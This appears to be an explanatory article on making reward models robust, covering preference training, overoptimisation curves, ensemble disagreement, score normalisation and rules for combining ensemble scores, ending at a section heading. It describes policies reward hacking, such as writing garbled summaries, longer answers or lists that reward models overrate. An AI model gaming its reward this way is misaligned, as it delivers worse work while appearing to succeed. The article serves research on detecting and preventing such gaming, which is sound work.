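# Making Reward Models Robust with Ensemble Disagreement and Adversarial Training

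## How reward models are trained and where they fail

A reward model is a neural network that scores a language model's response to a prompt. Developers train it on records of which responses people preferred, then use its score in place of human judgement while they train a language model, because people could not read and mark every response that such training produces. But reward models sometimes give high scores to bad responses, and a language model trained on the score will drift toward them. Some remedies compare the scores of several reward models (an ensemble) to look for these bad responses, then retrain the reward model on the responses they find, which is called adversarial training.

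Learned reward models are one of several sources of reward. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) also lists programs that check answers, as in mathematics and coding, and language models that grade answers against a rubric of written criteria, one criterion at a time.

### From human choices to a score

Most later work follows the method OpenAI used to turn GPT-3 into InstructGPT, described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022). About 40 contractors first wrote examples of good answers for the model to imitate. They then ranked different outputs for the same prompt, and OpenAI trained a reward model on those rankings, which covered some 33,000 prompts. Finally, OpenAI trained the language model to produce answers that the reward model scored highly. The contractors preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT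 to those of the original GPT-3, which was more than a hundred times larger.

The raw material is the preference pair: one prompt, two responses, and a note of which response a person chose. These choices are noisy. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, collected about 65,000 comparisons between summaries of Reddit posts, and found that even the researchers agreed with one another only 73 percent of the time. A reward model therefore has to predict how likely a choice is, and the usual tool for this is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952. Write r(A) and r(B) for the scores of two responses. The predicted probability that a person prefers A is

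P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

and the loss for one pair, the quantity that training tries to make small, is −log P for the response that the person actually chose. Suppose the chosen response scores 2 and the rejected one scores 1. The gap is 1, the probability is 0.73 and the loss is 0.31. Had the person chosen the other response, the probability would have been 0.27 and the loss 1.31, and training would have pushed the two scores toward the opposite order.

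This loss depends only on the difference between the two responses' scores. Adding 10 to every score therefore doesn't change it, and comparing raw scores from two separate reward models means little until they are rescaled. The loss also covers only responses that appear in some pair, so the network's scores for other kinds of text are extrapolations.

### Training against the score

The language model in training is called the policy, and its state before reinforcement learning is the starting policy. The policy writes a response, the reward model scores it, and a reinforcement learning algorithm, often proximal policy optimisation (PPO), makes high-scoring responses more probable. Left alone, this process can carry the policy a long way from ordinary text, so developers subtract a penalty for drift. In the version that Stiennon and colleagues used, the full reward for a response y to a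 prompt x is

R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log( π(y|x) / π₀(y|x) )

where π is the policy, π₀ the starting policy and β the strength of the penalty. If the policy has become ten times as likely as the starting policy to write some response, that response loses 2.3β from its score. The average of the log term over the policy's own responses is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, or KL, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. The penalty keeps the policy from collapsing onto a single kind of answer, and it keeps responses close to the sort on which the reward model trained.

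Reward hacking means raising the reward model's score without improving the real quality of responses, or while making it worse. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) lists reward gaming, overoptimisation and specification gaming among the names for it and for closely related problems. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) gave the first formal definition. Under this definition, a substitute reward is unhackable if raising its expected value can never lower the expected true reward. Over the set of all possible policies, this holds only if the two rewards rank policies identically or one of them is constant. A useful reward model will therefore be hackable by some policy, so the practical question is how much training it can withstand.

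Stiennon and colleagues asked people to compare summaries from policies trained to different degrees against a reward model. Light training improved the summaries, but heavier training made them worse, and eventually the reward model's scores were negatively correlated with human preference. In the same project, a policy was trained too hard against an early reward model. One of the Reddit posts it summarised came from a user whose own summary said, in effect, that he was 28, lived in San Jose and wanted to learn gymnastics. The policy's summary began "28yo dude stubbornly postponees start pursuing gymnastics hobby citing logistics reasons", followed by runs of question marks, swearing and a plea for help. Its summaries of quite different posts had the same oddities.

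### The gold-reward experiments

Tracing that rise and fall precisely would take an enormous number of human judgements. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced the human judges with a reward model of 6 billion parameters and treated its scores as the truth. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the one it scored higher as preferred. The researchers trained smaller reward models, from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels. They then optimised a policy against a small model and checked the results with the gold model. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) explain that the gold model should be larger because human preferences are too complex for a network of limited size to capture, and the difference in size imitates that.

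The small model's score kept rising as optimisation went on. The gold reward rose with it at first, peaked, and then fell. Gao and his co-authors fitted the gold curve with simple formulas in d, the square root of the KL between the policy and its starting point. For best-of-n sampling, which draws n responses and keeps the one with the highest score, the formula is

gold reward = d(α − βd)

and for reinforcement learning it is d(α − β log d). Here α sets the early gain and β (unrelated to the penalty strength above) the rate at which it erodes. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/2β and is back to zero at twice that distance, so a developer who overshoots the best point by a factor of two has thrown away the whole improvement. The fit was better than a description after the fact: the researchers chose the best-of-n formula on data up to n = 1,000, and it then held in a new run up to n = 60,000.

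Larger reward models and more training data both reduced the decline. The KL penalty stopped the policy earlier along the same curve without raising the curve, although Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their settings. Coste and colleagues repeated the experiment with openly available models and deliberately mislabelled a quarter of the pairs. They could prevent the decline with a strong enough KL penalty, but this made the final policy noticeably worse.

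These were GPT-3-era models, and the set-up measures how far a reward model is from its labels but does not measure how far the labels are from what people want. The same pattern also appears in newer work. In a medical training run in *Rubric Dropout* (2026), where the reward came from rubrics, the gold score peaked at 31.2 percent around step 240 and then declined, while the score used for training climbed to 72 percent. The pattern is not inevitable, because the errors that matter are the ones that favour particular responses. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the example of a reward model that is wrong by the same constant everywhere. It still ranks all responses correctly, so selecting the best of n by its score does no systematic harm.

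### Why unfamiliar responses are the usual place of failure

Ordinary noise in the learned scores cannot make the gold reward fall as selection for high scores gets stronger. Gao and colleagues consider the case where the learned score equals the gold reward plus independent noise, with the gold reward normally distributed and the noise either normal or tightly bounded. Selecting for high scores then partly selects for lucky noise, but the gold reward still rises. If the noise varies as much as the gold reward does, each extra point of score brings half a point of gold reward. A decline requires either a different kind of noise or some other mechanism, and they attribute most of it to out-of-distribution responses, meaning those unlike the examples on which the reward model trained.

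They use length as an example. If the longer answer is always better in the training pairs, the reward model learns that longer is better. This is accurate for the lengths in those pairs, but the policy then writes far longer answers, for which the rule no longer holds. Stiennon and colleagues found a real bias toward length when they had people make small edits that improved summaries. When the improved version was shorter, human judges preferred it 76.4 percent of the time, while the reward model preferred it only 62.6 percent of the time.

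Reinforcement learning makes such gaps worse than in an ordinary prediction task, because the policy's responses move toward whatever the reward model overrates. Ouyang and colleagues note that most of the comparisons behind InstructGPT came from policies that had not yet been through reinforcement learning, so the reward model was trained on relatively little of the kind of text it would later score. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical treatment of the method, explains that good predictions on the distribution of responses in the training data do not guarantee good predictions on the distribution the optimised policy produces.

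Even a crude change in the text can lower a reward model's accuracy. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) reports an experiment in which a reward model's accuracy at picking the better response fell from 72.3 percent on familiar material to 65.69 percent after the experimenters replaced some words with random ones. Reward models can also score well on a benchmark but work less well in training. *RewardBench 2* (2025) reports that some reward models did well on its benchmark and in best-of-n selection but lagged when used to train a policy with PPO. These models had trained on unfamiliar prompts or started from a different base model than the policy.

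Collecting more comparisons of the usual kind improves reward models, but slowly. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) trained reward models on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons and found that the peak gain in gold reward increases linearly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. Over this range, the number of comparisons grows 500-fold, while the square-root term grows by only about 40 percent. This slow improvement is a good reason to choose additional comparisons carefully.

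### Judging the answer and judging the steps

The reward models described so far score a whole response. There is a second option for reasoning problems, and a short solution to the following problem shows the difference. A square garden has sides of 4 metres, and fencing costs 5 dollars a metre. How much does it cost to fence the garden?

1. The length of the fence equals the garden's area, which is side times side.
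2. 4 × 4 = 16, so the fence is 16 metres long.
3. 16 × 5 = 80, so the fence costs 80 dollars.

The answer is right only because the area and perimeter of a square with sides of 4 are both 16. Step 1 is still wrong, and for a garden with sides of 5 metres it would give 25 metres of fence instead of 20.

An outcome reward model scores the whole solution or its final answer. If its training labels come from an answer key, the solution above counts as correct. A process reward model scores each step. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) trained a process reward model to estimate the probability that each step is correct, and multiplied the probabilities to score the solution. If the three steps above received 0.10, 0.95 and 0.97, the solution would score 0.09.

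On recent science and mathematics exam questions, the solutions their process reward model picked from 100 attempts were correct 72.9 percent of the time, compared with 63.8 percent for the outcome model. Training the process model took about 800,000 human labels on individual steps. An earlier paper, *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022), found that the two approaches produced similar rates of wrong final answers on grade-school problems. But when reinforcement learning rewarded only correct final answers, at least 12.4 percent of the solutions with correct answers still contained a bad step, compared with 3.8 percent for the best process-based method. Surprisingly, the paper's outcome reward models agreed more closely with human labels on the steps than with the answer-key labels they were trained on, so outcome and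 process models can behave more alike than their definitions suggest.

### A proposal from 2016

The idea of searching for a reward function's mistakes predates these experiments. In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) observed that a learning system has a strong incentive to exploit errors in its reward function, which is static and cannot respond. They suggested making the reward function an agent that searches for situations the learning system rates highly but a human would rate poorly. They described this in one paragraph of a list of possible defences, without an algorithm or an experiment. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) still described reward gaming as solvable in principle by improving the reward model, but called the doubt about whether this would work in practice "possibly the greatest weakness of reward modeling".

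The proposal required a search procedure that reliably finds bad responses with high scores, and a way to judge each response it finds. The 2016 paper left the judging to people, which Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025) say in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* would be expensive and difficult. The 2016 paper also required the checking agent to be more powerful, "in a somewhat subtle sense", than the system it checked, and nobody knew how to guarantee that.

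In mathematics, an answer key can show that a solution is wrong. Lightman and colleagues used this to choose which solutions to send for labelling, picking those that their current process reward model rated highly despite an incorrect final answer. The model had to be mistaken about at least one step in each of these solutions. In a smaller simulation, with a large reward model in place of the human labellers, this selection was about 2.6 times as data-efficient as labelling randomly drawn solutions. Retraining the selecting model as labels came in was unstable, and they could not diagnose why.

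No answer key exists for a letter of advice or a summary, so Adv-RM, the method of Bukharin and colleagues, uses a second reward model instead and treats a response as suspect when that model gives it a low score. In their 2016 list, Amodei and colleagues had also recommended combining several rewards, but they cautioned that some bad behaviour may mislead all of the reward functions together. The same caution applies to Adv-RM's use of a second model.

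## Building an ensemble and measuring its disagreement

The second reward model in Adv-RM can expose a bad response only if it does not make the same mistake as the first. An ensemble therefore needs members that differ from one another, and their scores must be on the same scale before they can be compared.

### Making the members differ

The simplest way to build an ensemble is to train the reward model several times with different random seeds. Developers usually build a reward model by replacing the last layer of a pretrained language model with a new one that outputs a single number. The seed sets the new layer's starting weights and the order of the training pairs. Models trained with different seeds fit the training pairs about equally well but may score unfamiliar text differently. In their controlled experiments, Bukharin and colleagues changed only the seed for the data order.

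Members can also train on different data. In *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, Gleave and Irving (2022) randomly gave each preference pair a weight of 2 or 0, separately for each member, so each member learned from about half of the pairs. A bigger change is to start the members from different base models. When Bukharin and colleagues attacked reward models that companies had released, they checked Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B against Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Reward, which has a different base model and is more than twice as large.

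Full-size members take a lot of compute, so many ensembles share most of one network. *RewardUQ* (2026), a comparison of ways to estimate a reward model's uncertainty, describes several versions. Some developers attach separate scoring heads, small final layers that each turn the network's internal representation of the text into a score. Others give each member its own low-rank adapter (LoRA), a small set of trained weights that modifies a frozen network. With dropout, developers train only one model and have it score the same response several times, each time with different random parts switched off.

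*RewardUQ* tested base models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, and no design performed best in every test. The starting network mattered more than the design: heads on a frozen network did well when that network had already been trained as a reward model, and worse when it was a general-purpose language model. The tests used a benchmark of preference pairs and did not include reinforcement learning.

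*Controllable Diversity in Normalization-Based Implicit Ensembles via Softmax-Temperature Modulation* (2026) points out that ensemble members that share a network show only part of the disagreement that independent models would show. The missing part comes from extracting different features from the input. It is also the part most likely to reveal an unfamiliar input, because the shared network represents such inputs badly.

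Separate fine-tuning runs have a milder version of the same problem if they start from one base model. Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo (2026), in *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models*, measured disagreement among language models that shared the early part of their training and then branched. Disagreement fell as the shared part got longer, following a power law. They studied next-word prediction, but reward models with a common base share all of its pretraining. *Helping or Herding?* (2023) reports that even a common pretraining dataset limits diversity.

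Reward heads that share one network can still disagree. According to its appendix, *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan, 2025) uses ten linear heads on a single copy of Gemma-2B-it, a small Google model, although the paper describes them as ten "independently trained" reward models. The researchers first trained the whole network with one head on about 50,000 preference pairs. They then added nine heads, froze the rest of the network and trained only the ten heads, which have 20,480 weights in total. On four sets of benchmark prompts, the variance of the ten raw scores for a preferred response ranged from 3 to 14.

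The score gap between the preferred and rejected responses also varied across heads, so the heads differ by more than additive constants. Banerjee and colleagues interpret this as meaningful variation in learned preferences, but some of the variance might disappear once the scores are on one scale. If one head's scores were double another's, the two heads would produce different gaps while ranking every pair the same way.

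An analogy from robotics shows how models that share features can become less accurate without disagreeing more. Khan and Šiljak (2026), in *Nothing to Disagree About*, trained three networks on the same frozen image features to predict how a block would move when a robot pushed it. When the floor became slippery, the error in the predicted position grew to 2.79 times its normal size, while disagreement fell to 0.77 times its normal level. A change of lighting, which doesn't affect the block's motion, raised disagreement. The image features contained evidence of the sliding, but none of the three predictors used it, so it couldn't make them disagree.

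Using separate full models instead of heads on a shared trunk may help. In another robotics experiment, *Right Ranking, Wrong Scale* (2026) replaced five heads with five full models, and the ratio of error to spread improved by a factor of 2.0. The full models also had 3.5 times as many parameters, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of sharing a trunk.

The number of members varies widely. Adv-RM uses two, Banerjee and colleagues used ten, and Gleave and Irving went up to 42. Every full-size member has to score every response, so compute grows in proportion to the number of members. The benefit of adding members depends on how much error they share.

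### Putting the scores on one scale

The Bradley-Terry loss ignores constants, so one member may score ordinary responses around 2 and another around −4 without either being wrong. *RewardUQ* warns that this can produce large standard deviations that have nothing to do with uncertainty, and its training loss includes a term that pulls scores toward zero. Bukharin and colleagues normalise each reward model to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1:

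z = (s − μ) / τ

Here s is a member's raw score, and μ and τ are the mean and standard deviation of that member's scores on a reference set of responses. Afrin and Shihab (2026) use the same formula in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* and keep the reference set separate from the responses they later search or test.

Disagreement is the standard deviation of the normalised scores. For J members with scores z₁ to z_J and average z̄, it is

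disagreement = √( [ (z₁ − z̄)² + … + (z_J − z̄)² ] / J )

Some authors divide by J − 1 instead, which multiplies every value by the same factor and leaves the ranking of responses unchanged. Suppose three reward models score two responses to the same prompt:

| Reward model | Reference mean and standard deviation | Response 1, raw and normalised | Response 2, raw and normalised |
|---|---|---|---|
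| A | 2.0 and 1.5 | 3.5 → 1.0 | 5.0 → 2.0 |
| B | −4.0 and 3.0 | −1.6 → 0.8 | −7.0 → −1.0 |
| C | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.9 → 0.8 | 0.6 → 0.2 |

All three models score response 1 a little under one standard deviation above average, so their disagreement is 0.09. With the raw scores, it would have been 2.08. Their disagreement on response 2 is 1.23, because A scores it far above average and B scores it well below.

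With two members, each score differs from the average by half the gap between them, so the disagreement is |z₁ − z₂| / 2. For A and B alone, response 2 has a disagreement of 3.0 / 2 = 1.5. Swapping the two scores would give the same result, so disagreement doesn't show which score is wrong.

Normalising over a whole reference set doesn't remove differences between members that are specific to certain prompts. Suppose B scores every answer to a medical question one point lower than A does. Their disagreement will then be at least 0.5 on a typical medical answer, good or bad, so medical prompts as a group will look suspicious. Afrin and Shihab treat this difference as a separate term, the prompt offset. It doesn't change which response to a given prompt has the highest average score, and subtracting each member's average for that prompt removes it.

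### What disagreement can reveal

Once the offsets are gone, each member's score has three parts:

z_j = q + c + u_j

The response's true quality is q, the error shared by every member is c, and the individual error of member j is u_j. In the simplest version of the model that Afrin and Shihab analyse, the errors average to zero over the responses to a prompt, and the individual errors are independent of one another and of c.

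Take the average over J members. It equals q + c plus the average of the individual errors, so the variance of its error is

Var(c) + Var(u) / J

More members shrink the second term and leave the first untouched. Averaging therefore removes individual error only.

Now subtract the average from one member's score, as the disagreement formula does. Both q and c cancel, leaving u_j minus the average individual error. The expected square of the disagreement is

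(J − 1)/J × Var(u)

and contains nothing about the shared error.

Give each member a total error variance of 1, and write ρ for the correlation between the errors of any two members. The shared error then has variance ρ and the individual error 1 − ρ. A correlation of 0.65 is a reasonable case to work through, because Afrin and Shihab fitted that value to two real reward models. For four members the results are:

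| Quantity | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.65 |
|---|---|---|
| Variance of the average's error | 0.25 | 0.74 |
| Effective size | 4 | 1.36 |
| Expected squared disagreement | 0.75 | 0.26 |

Effective size is the number of independent members whose average would be just as accurate. For J members with correlation ρ, it is J / (1 + (J − 1)ρ). At a correlation of 0.65, ten members have an effective size of about 1.46, and adding more can never raise it above 1/0.65, or about 1.54. After the first few members, lowering the correlation helps far more than adding another model.

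The two variances in each column add up to 1, so for members of a given accuracy, an ensemble that disagrees less has a less accurate average. This is easy to misread because high disagreement is the warning sign on any single response. An ensemble that seldom disagrees may have accurate members or members that make the same mistakes.

Ensemble scores alone cannot distinguish real differences in quality from errors that every member shares. If every member scores long answers one point higher than short ones, long answers may really be one point better, or every member may overrate length by one point. The scores are identical in both cases. More generally, adding any zero-mean function h of the response to the true quality q and subtracting it from the shared error c leaves their sum unchanged, so the scores and any statistic computed from them also stay the same. Afrin and Shihab conclude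 that detecting shared error requires either outside evidence of quality or an assumption about how the errors are structured.

Logical consistency can supply some of that structure. If several models all call both a statement and its negation true, they share an error that we can detect without an answer key. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) counts these shared contradictions to get a lower bound on shared error. The count misses errors that the models make consistently, such as a steady preference for long answers, because they produce no contradiction.

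Adv-RM searches for responses with high ensemble disagreement, so it can find responses that one member overrates on its own, but it gets no signal from responses that all members overrate equally.

### How error grows with the number of candidates

When best-of-n sampling picks from K responses by the ensemble's average score, the chosen response's score tends to exceed its quality, because selection favours lucky errors. If the average's error is normally distributed with variance v, the chance that a given response has an error above t is at most e^(−t²/2v). Among K responses, an error of that size becomes likely only when K × e^(−t²/2v) is around 1. Solving for t gives

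t = √(2v log K)

Afrin and Shihab prove that, ignoring prompt offsets, the expected overstatement for the chosen response cannot exceed this value. On average, the chosen response falls short of the best available one by at most twice this value. With 32 candidates and the four members in the table, the limit on overstatement is 1.32 at zero correlation and 2.26 at a correlation of 0.65. With 1,024 candidates, the limits are 1.86 and 3.20. Having 32 times as many candidates therefore raises the limit by only 41 percent, whereas the shared error at a correlation of 0.65 raises it by 72 percent for any number of candidates.

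These are upper limits, and actual errors can be well below them. For two real reward models and 32 candidates, the largest error averaged 1.02, while the calculated limit was 2.20. The proof also requires very large errors to remain rare for every new candidate. Afrin and Shihab say their guarantee does not cover reinforcement learning, which can break that condition by moving the policy toward text with larger errors.

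### The effective size of real ensembles

Afrin and Shihab also measured an ensemble of four existing reward models, two built on DeBERTa (an older, smaller type of language model), one on Gemma 2B and one on Mistral 7B. The models scored responses from two small language models, and a fifth reward model, from the Llama family, was used as a proxy for true quality. The ensemble's effective size was only 1.56 for one set of responses and 1.49 for the other, even though its four models came from three families.

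With 32 candidates, the four-member ensemble's average score overstated the chosen response's quality by 33 to 46 percent less than a single DeBERTa model's score did. The quality gap between the chosen response and the best candidate shrank less, by 10 to 16 percent. The comparison did not separate the effect of ensemble size from the effect of which models were in the ensemble.

The figure of 1.5 is uncertain because the Llama model makes mistakes too. When it misjudges a response, all four members appear to be wrong by the same amount, which looks like shared error. If the Llama model's error were as large as theirs, four members with completely independent errors would seem to have an effective size of 1.6 instead of 4. The bias runs the other way if the Llama model shares the members' mistakes, because subtracting its score then hides part of the shared error.

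Using two proxy reward models with unrelated errors would solve the problem, and this correction worked in a simulation, but such pairs are hard to find in practice. When Afrin and Shihab compared two reward models from different families, the rank correlation between their scores was 0.42 on grade-school mathematics and −0.21 on open-ended prompts, where the models tended to favour opposite responses.

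Other measurements do suggest that the problem is real. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) compared language-model judges with reference labels and found that nine judges had an effective size of 2.18. On mathematics problems with an answer key, Afrin and Shihab found that the average of five reward models picked a correct solution 2.8 percentage points more often than single members did (95 percent interval 0.3 to 5.8). The language model solved only about 3 percent of these problems per attempt, which left little room for any method to do well.

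The balance between the two kinds of error may change as models grow. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues found that disagreement among language models shrinks by 17 to 37 percent for each tenfold increase in size, depending on the model family. The error that the ensemble fails to remove shrinks faster, so disagreement accounts for a growing share of what the models get wrong. It is an open question whether this holds for reward models, which learn from far less data and from noisy human choices.

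### Disagreement as a guide to new training data

If a reward model is likely to be wrong where an ensemble disagrees, labelling those examples first should improve it more per label. Gleave and Irving tested this idea in 2022. They fine-tuned the members of an ensemble from the same 417-million-parameter language model, using human comparisons of Reddit summaries that Stiennon and colleagues had collected. Their program selected from about 93,000 comparisons whose labels were hidden, and it could retrieve up to 4,096 labels. At each step it drew 16 comparisons at random and retrieved the label of the one it estimated to be most informative.

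One version chose the comparison on which the ensemble members' predicted probabilities varied most. Another picked a member at random and followed its highest predicted reward. A third used no ensemble and chose the comparison whose predicted probability was closest to 50%. Over five training runs, none of them produced a significantly more accurate reward model than choosing comparisons at random.

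Gleave and Irving ran a second experiment to find the reason. They trained one reward model on all the human data, treated its predictions as the truth, and trained ensembles on labels drawn from those predictions, so that they could compare the disagreement on each example with the actual error. The rank correlation was 0.25 for three members and 0.36 for 42, so even the largest ensemble's disagreement explained only about 13 percent of the variation in error. Training the members on different data made no significant difference. The researchers suspected that members fine-tuned from the same pretrained model were too similar, and suggested pretraining several models instead.

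This experiment covered one summarisation task with small models. *RewardUQ* cites three later studies, from 2024 and 2025, as evidence that choosing comparisons by uncertainty can reduce the number of labels a reward model needs. A trial by Afrin and Shihab was inconclusive. They trained one copy of a 1.5-billion-parameter policy on preference pairs from prompts with high disagreement, and another on pairs from randomly chosen prompts. A separate judge model scored the first copy slightly higher in all three repetitions, by 0.023 on average, but the 95 percent interval ran from −0.023 to 0.069.

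Gleave and Irving's program could choose only among existing summaries, and they noted that newly written ones might have been more informative, a caveat that matters for Adv-RM. Bukharin and colleagues later compared the two situations directly, using two reward models that differed only in seed and a larger one as the gold reward. They measured disagreement in a way that gives extra weight to a low score from the second model. This measure's correlation with the gold reward was −0.05 on ordinary responses from the starting policy and −0.70 on responses that a policy had learned to write so that the two scores would diverge.

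## Penalising disagreement while the policy is trained

Developers can also use an ensemble without retraining any of its members. They combine the members' scores into one reward, usually lowering it where the members disagree, and train the policy on that reward. This reduces how much the policy gains from an error that only one member makes, but it doesn't correct the members' errors.

### Three rules for combining scores

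Write z₁ to z_J for the normalised scores that J reward models give to one response. The three most common rules are:

mean = (z₁ + … + z_J) / J

minimum = the lowest of z₁ to z_J

penalised mean = mean − λ × disagreement

The number λ sets the strength of the penalty. The table applies the rules to three responses to the same prompt, with λ = 1.

| Response | Scores from three models | Mean | Minimum | Penalised mean |
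|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.0, 1.5, −0.3 | 1.40 | −0.30 | 0.05 |
| 2 | 1.5, 1.5, 0.6 | 1.20 | 0.60 | 0.78 |
| 3 | 0.8, 0.7, 0.7 | 0.73 | 0.70 | 0.69 |

The mean picks response 1, largely because one model gives it 3.0. The minimum picks response 3, which no model rates very high or very low. The penalised mean picks response 2 when λ is between about 0.22 and about 1.24, response 1 when λ is lower, and response 3 when it is higher.

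Some versions subtract λ times the variance, which is the square of the disagreement. Doubling every score then doubles the mean but quadruples the penalty, so a λ that works in one experiment may not suit another with scores on a different scale.

Unlike the mean, the minimum is sensitive to the prompt offsets described earlier. If one model scores every answer to a medical question lower than the other models do, its score will always be the minimum, and the ensemble will score medical answers exactly as that model would alone.

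The penalised mean has a different flaw. Scores of 0, 0 and 3 have a mean of 1 and a disagreement of 1.41, so with λ = 1 the result is −0.41, lower than any of the three scores. Raising the 3 would lower the result further. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive a rule that avoids this:

combined score = −b log( (e^(−z₁/b) + … + e^(−z_J/b)) / J )

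The formula comes from imagining an adversary who shifts weight toward the lowest scores but is penalised for moving away from equal weights, with b setting the strength of the penalty. A very large b gives the mean and a very small b gives the minimum. In between, the result is roughly mean − variance/(2b), so the variance penalty approximates this rule. The approximation fails when b is small. For response 1 with b = 0.25, the full formula gives −0.03 and the approximation gives −2.24.

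Hahami and colleagues suggest setting b equal to the strength of the KL penalty, which would leave no λ to tune, although they note that the two need not be equal. They also calculate that a variance estimate from five ensemble members has a typical error of about 71 percent. Their paper contains no experiments.

### The first tests

Coste and colleagues tested the three rules in 2023, using the variance version of the penalty. They trained five 44-million-parameter reward models on the same data with different seeds, and used a 7-billion-parameter gold model to score the results. In best-of-n selection with up to 12,500 candidates, the ensembles raised the final gold reward by up to about 30 percent over the average single model. When a quarter of the training labels were wrong, the improvement reached about 75 percent. With these labels, the gold reward still declined at high n under the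 mean, but not under the minimum or the penalised mean.

Reinforcement learning was harder to control. Without a KL penalty, the minimum and the penalised mean reduced the decline in gold reward but did not stop it. Adding a KL penalty of strength 0.01 stopped it without noticeably reducing performance. A single reward model needed a penalty twenty times as strong, which did reduce performance.

Coste and colleagues also tracked disagreement during reinforcement learning. With noisy labels, the variance of the ensemble's scores grew about 2.5-fold when the policy trained on the mean, but only by about 20 percent when it trained on the penalised mean. Training on the mean therefore moves the policy toward responses on which the members disagree, and the penalty largely prevents this.

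An ensemble that shares one network may work about as well as separate reward models. In *Scalable Ensembling for Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation*, Ahmed, Rafailov and colleagues (2024) put three scoring heads on a shared network and used the lowest score as the reward. Their policies earned about the same gold reward as policies trained with three separate reward models, while using less memory and training time. They tested this on one dataset, with a 1.3-billion-parameter policy.

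### Different pretraining helps, but some failures remain

*Helping or Herding?*, a paper from Google researchers, tested whether ensemble members need to differ before they learn from preferences. The researchers pretrained five copies of T5, an older language model, from scratch at each of three sizes, using different random seeds. They then fine-tuned each copy five times, which gave 25 reward models per task and size.

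The 25 models were almost equally accurate on familiar data. At the largest size, 3 billion parameters, their accuracy on pairs of Reddit summaries averaged 71.4 percent, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. But when two of them each picked the best of 16 summaries, they agreed only 57 percent of the time if they came from the same pretraining run and 40 percent if they did not.

The researchers then built ensembles of five reward models, which selected a response from 64 summaries or 32 assistant replies. The table shows the percentage of cases in which a larger T5 reward model preferred the selected response to one from the starting policy.

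| Rule | Summaries, same pretraining | Summaries, different pretraining | Replies, same pretraining | Replies, different pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 87.3 | 90.0 | 80.5 | 81.6 |
| Penalised mean | 87.2 | 89.5 | 78.8 | 79.7 |
| Minimum | 86.8 | 88.3 | 78.8 | 79.2 |

The average single reward model reached 85.3 percent on summaries and 77.9 percent on replies. Pretraining the ensemble members differently improved the results of every rule on both tasks, and the mean did best in every column. The more cautious rules did slightly better only on summaries, when the reward models were smaller.

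During reinforcement learning, the larger T5 model's score sometimes fell while the training reward rose. This happened most often with single reward models and least often with ensembles whose members had different pretraining. PaLM 2, a language model that was not trained on the preference data, served as a second judge. It detected more reward hacking than the T5 judge, which was trained on the same data as the reward models and probably shared some of their errors.

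Several kinds of reward hacking persisted with every ensemble. After training, about half of the assistant's replies were lists, compared with about 8 percent of both the preferred and the rejected replies in the preference data. Summaries doubled in length and copied passages about twice as long from the original post. When the reward was for factual accuracy, summaries became shorter and left out numbers. Disagreement did not reveal these changes because all the ensemble members rewarded them.

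Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, prove that a policy trained on the average of enough reward models performs almost as well as one trained on the true reward if the models' errors are unbiased, but not if the models share errors.

### How much the rule matters

In August 2026, Afrin and Shihab also found little difference between the rules when they tested six of them on 120 mathematics problems, with five reward models and 32 attempted solutions per problem. The mean picked a correct solution for 10.0 percent of the problems. The minimum, the penalised mean and a weighting based on the correlations between the members' errors each reached 10.8 percent, which is one more problem than the mean. CARE, which models hidden influences that the members share, reached 9.2 percent, and the best single reward model reached 7.5 percent.

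None of these differences from the mean was statistically reliable. The 2.8-point gain from using five reward models instead of one was larger than the gain from any change of ensemble rule.

Picking the best of 32 responses is mild optimisation. The KL divergence from the starting policy is at most 2.5, compared with 8.4 for the best of 12,500. Cautious rules might therefore matter more under heavier optimisation or with noisier labels, where Coste and colleagues saw the mean fail.

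The reinforcement learning runs in *Helping or Herding?* went further from the starting policy, though, and the mean still did about as well as the penalised mean. With 770-million-parameter reward models and the weakest KL penalty, summaries scored 2.04 when the policy was trained on the mean of an ensemble whose members had different pretraining, 2.02 with the penalised mean of that ensemble, and 1.43 with a single reward model.

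A penalty can also be based on something other than ensemble disagreement. In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) trained a second network to predict one reward model's internal features on typical responses, then subtracted the second network's prediction error from the reward. This error can be large on strange text even if several reward models would agree on the wrong score. With 512 attempts per mathematics problem, choosing the response with the highest reward gave a correct answer 71.5 percent of the time, and choosing by the penalised score gave 81.1 percent. Choosing the response with the lowest prediction error, regardless of reward, gave 80.3 percent, so almost all of the gain came from avoiding unusual responses.

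In *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) consider ensembles too computationally demanding to run throughout reinforcement learning. They instead use a single reward model that predicts a range for each score, and they give responses with a wide range less influence on the policy's training.

### A result against caution

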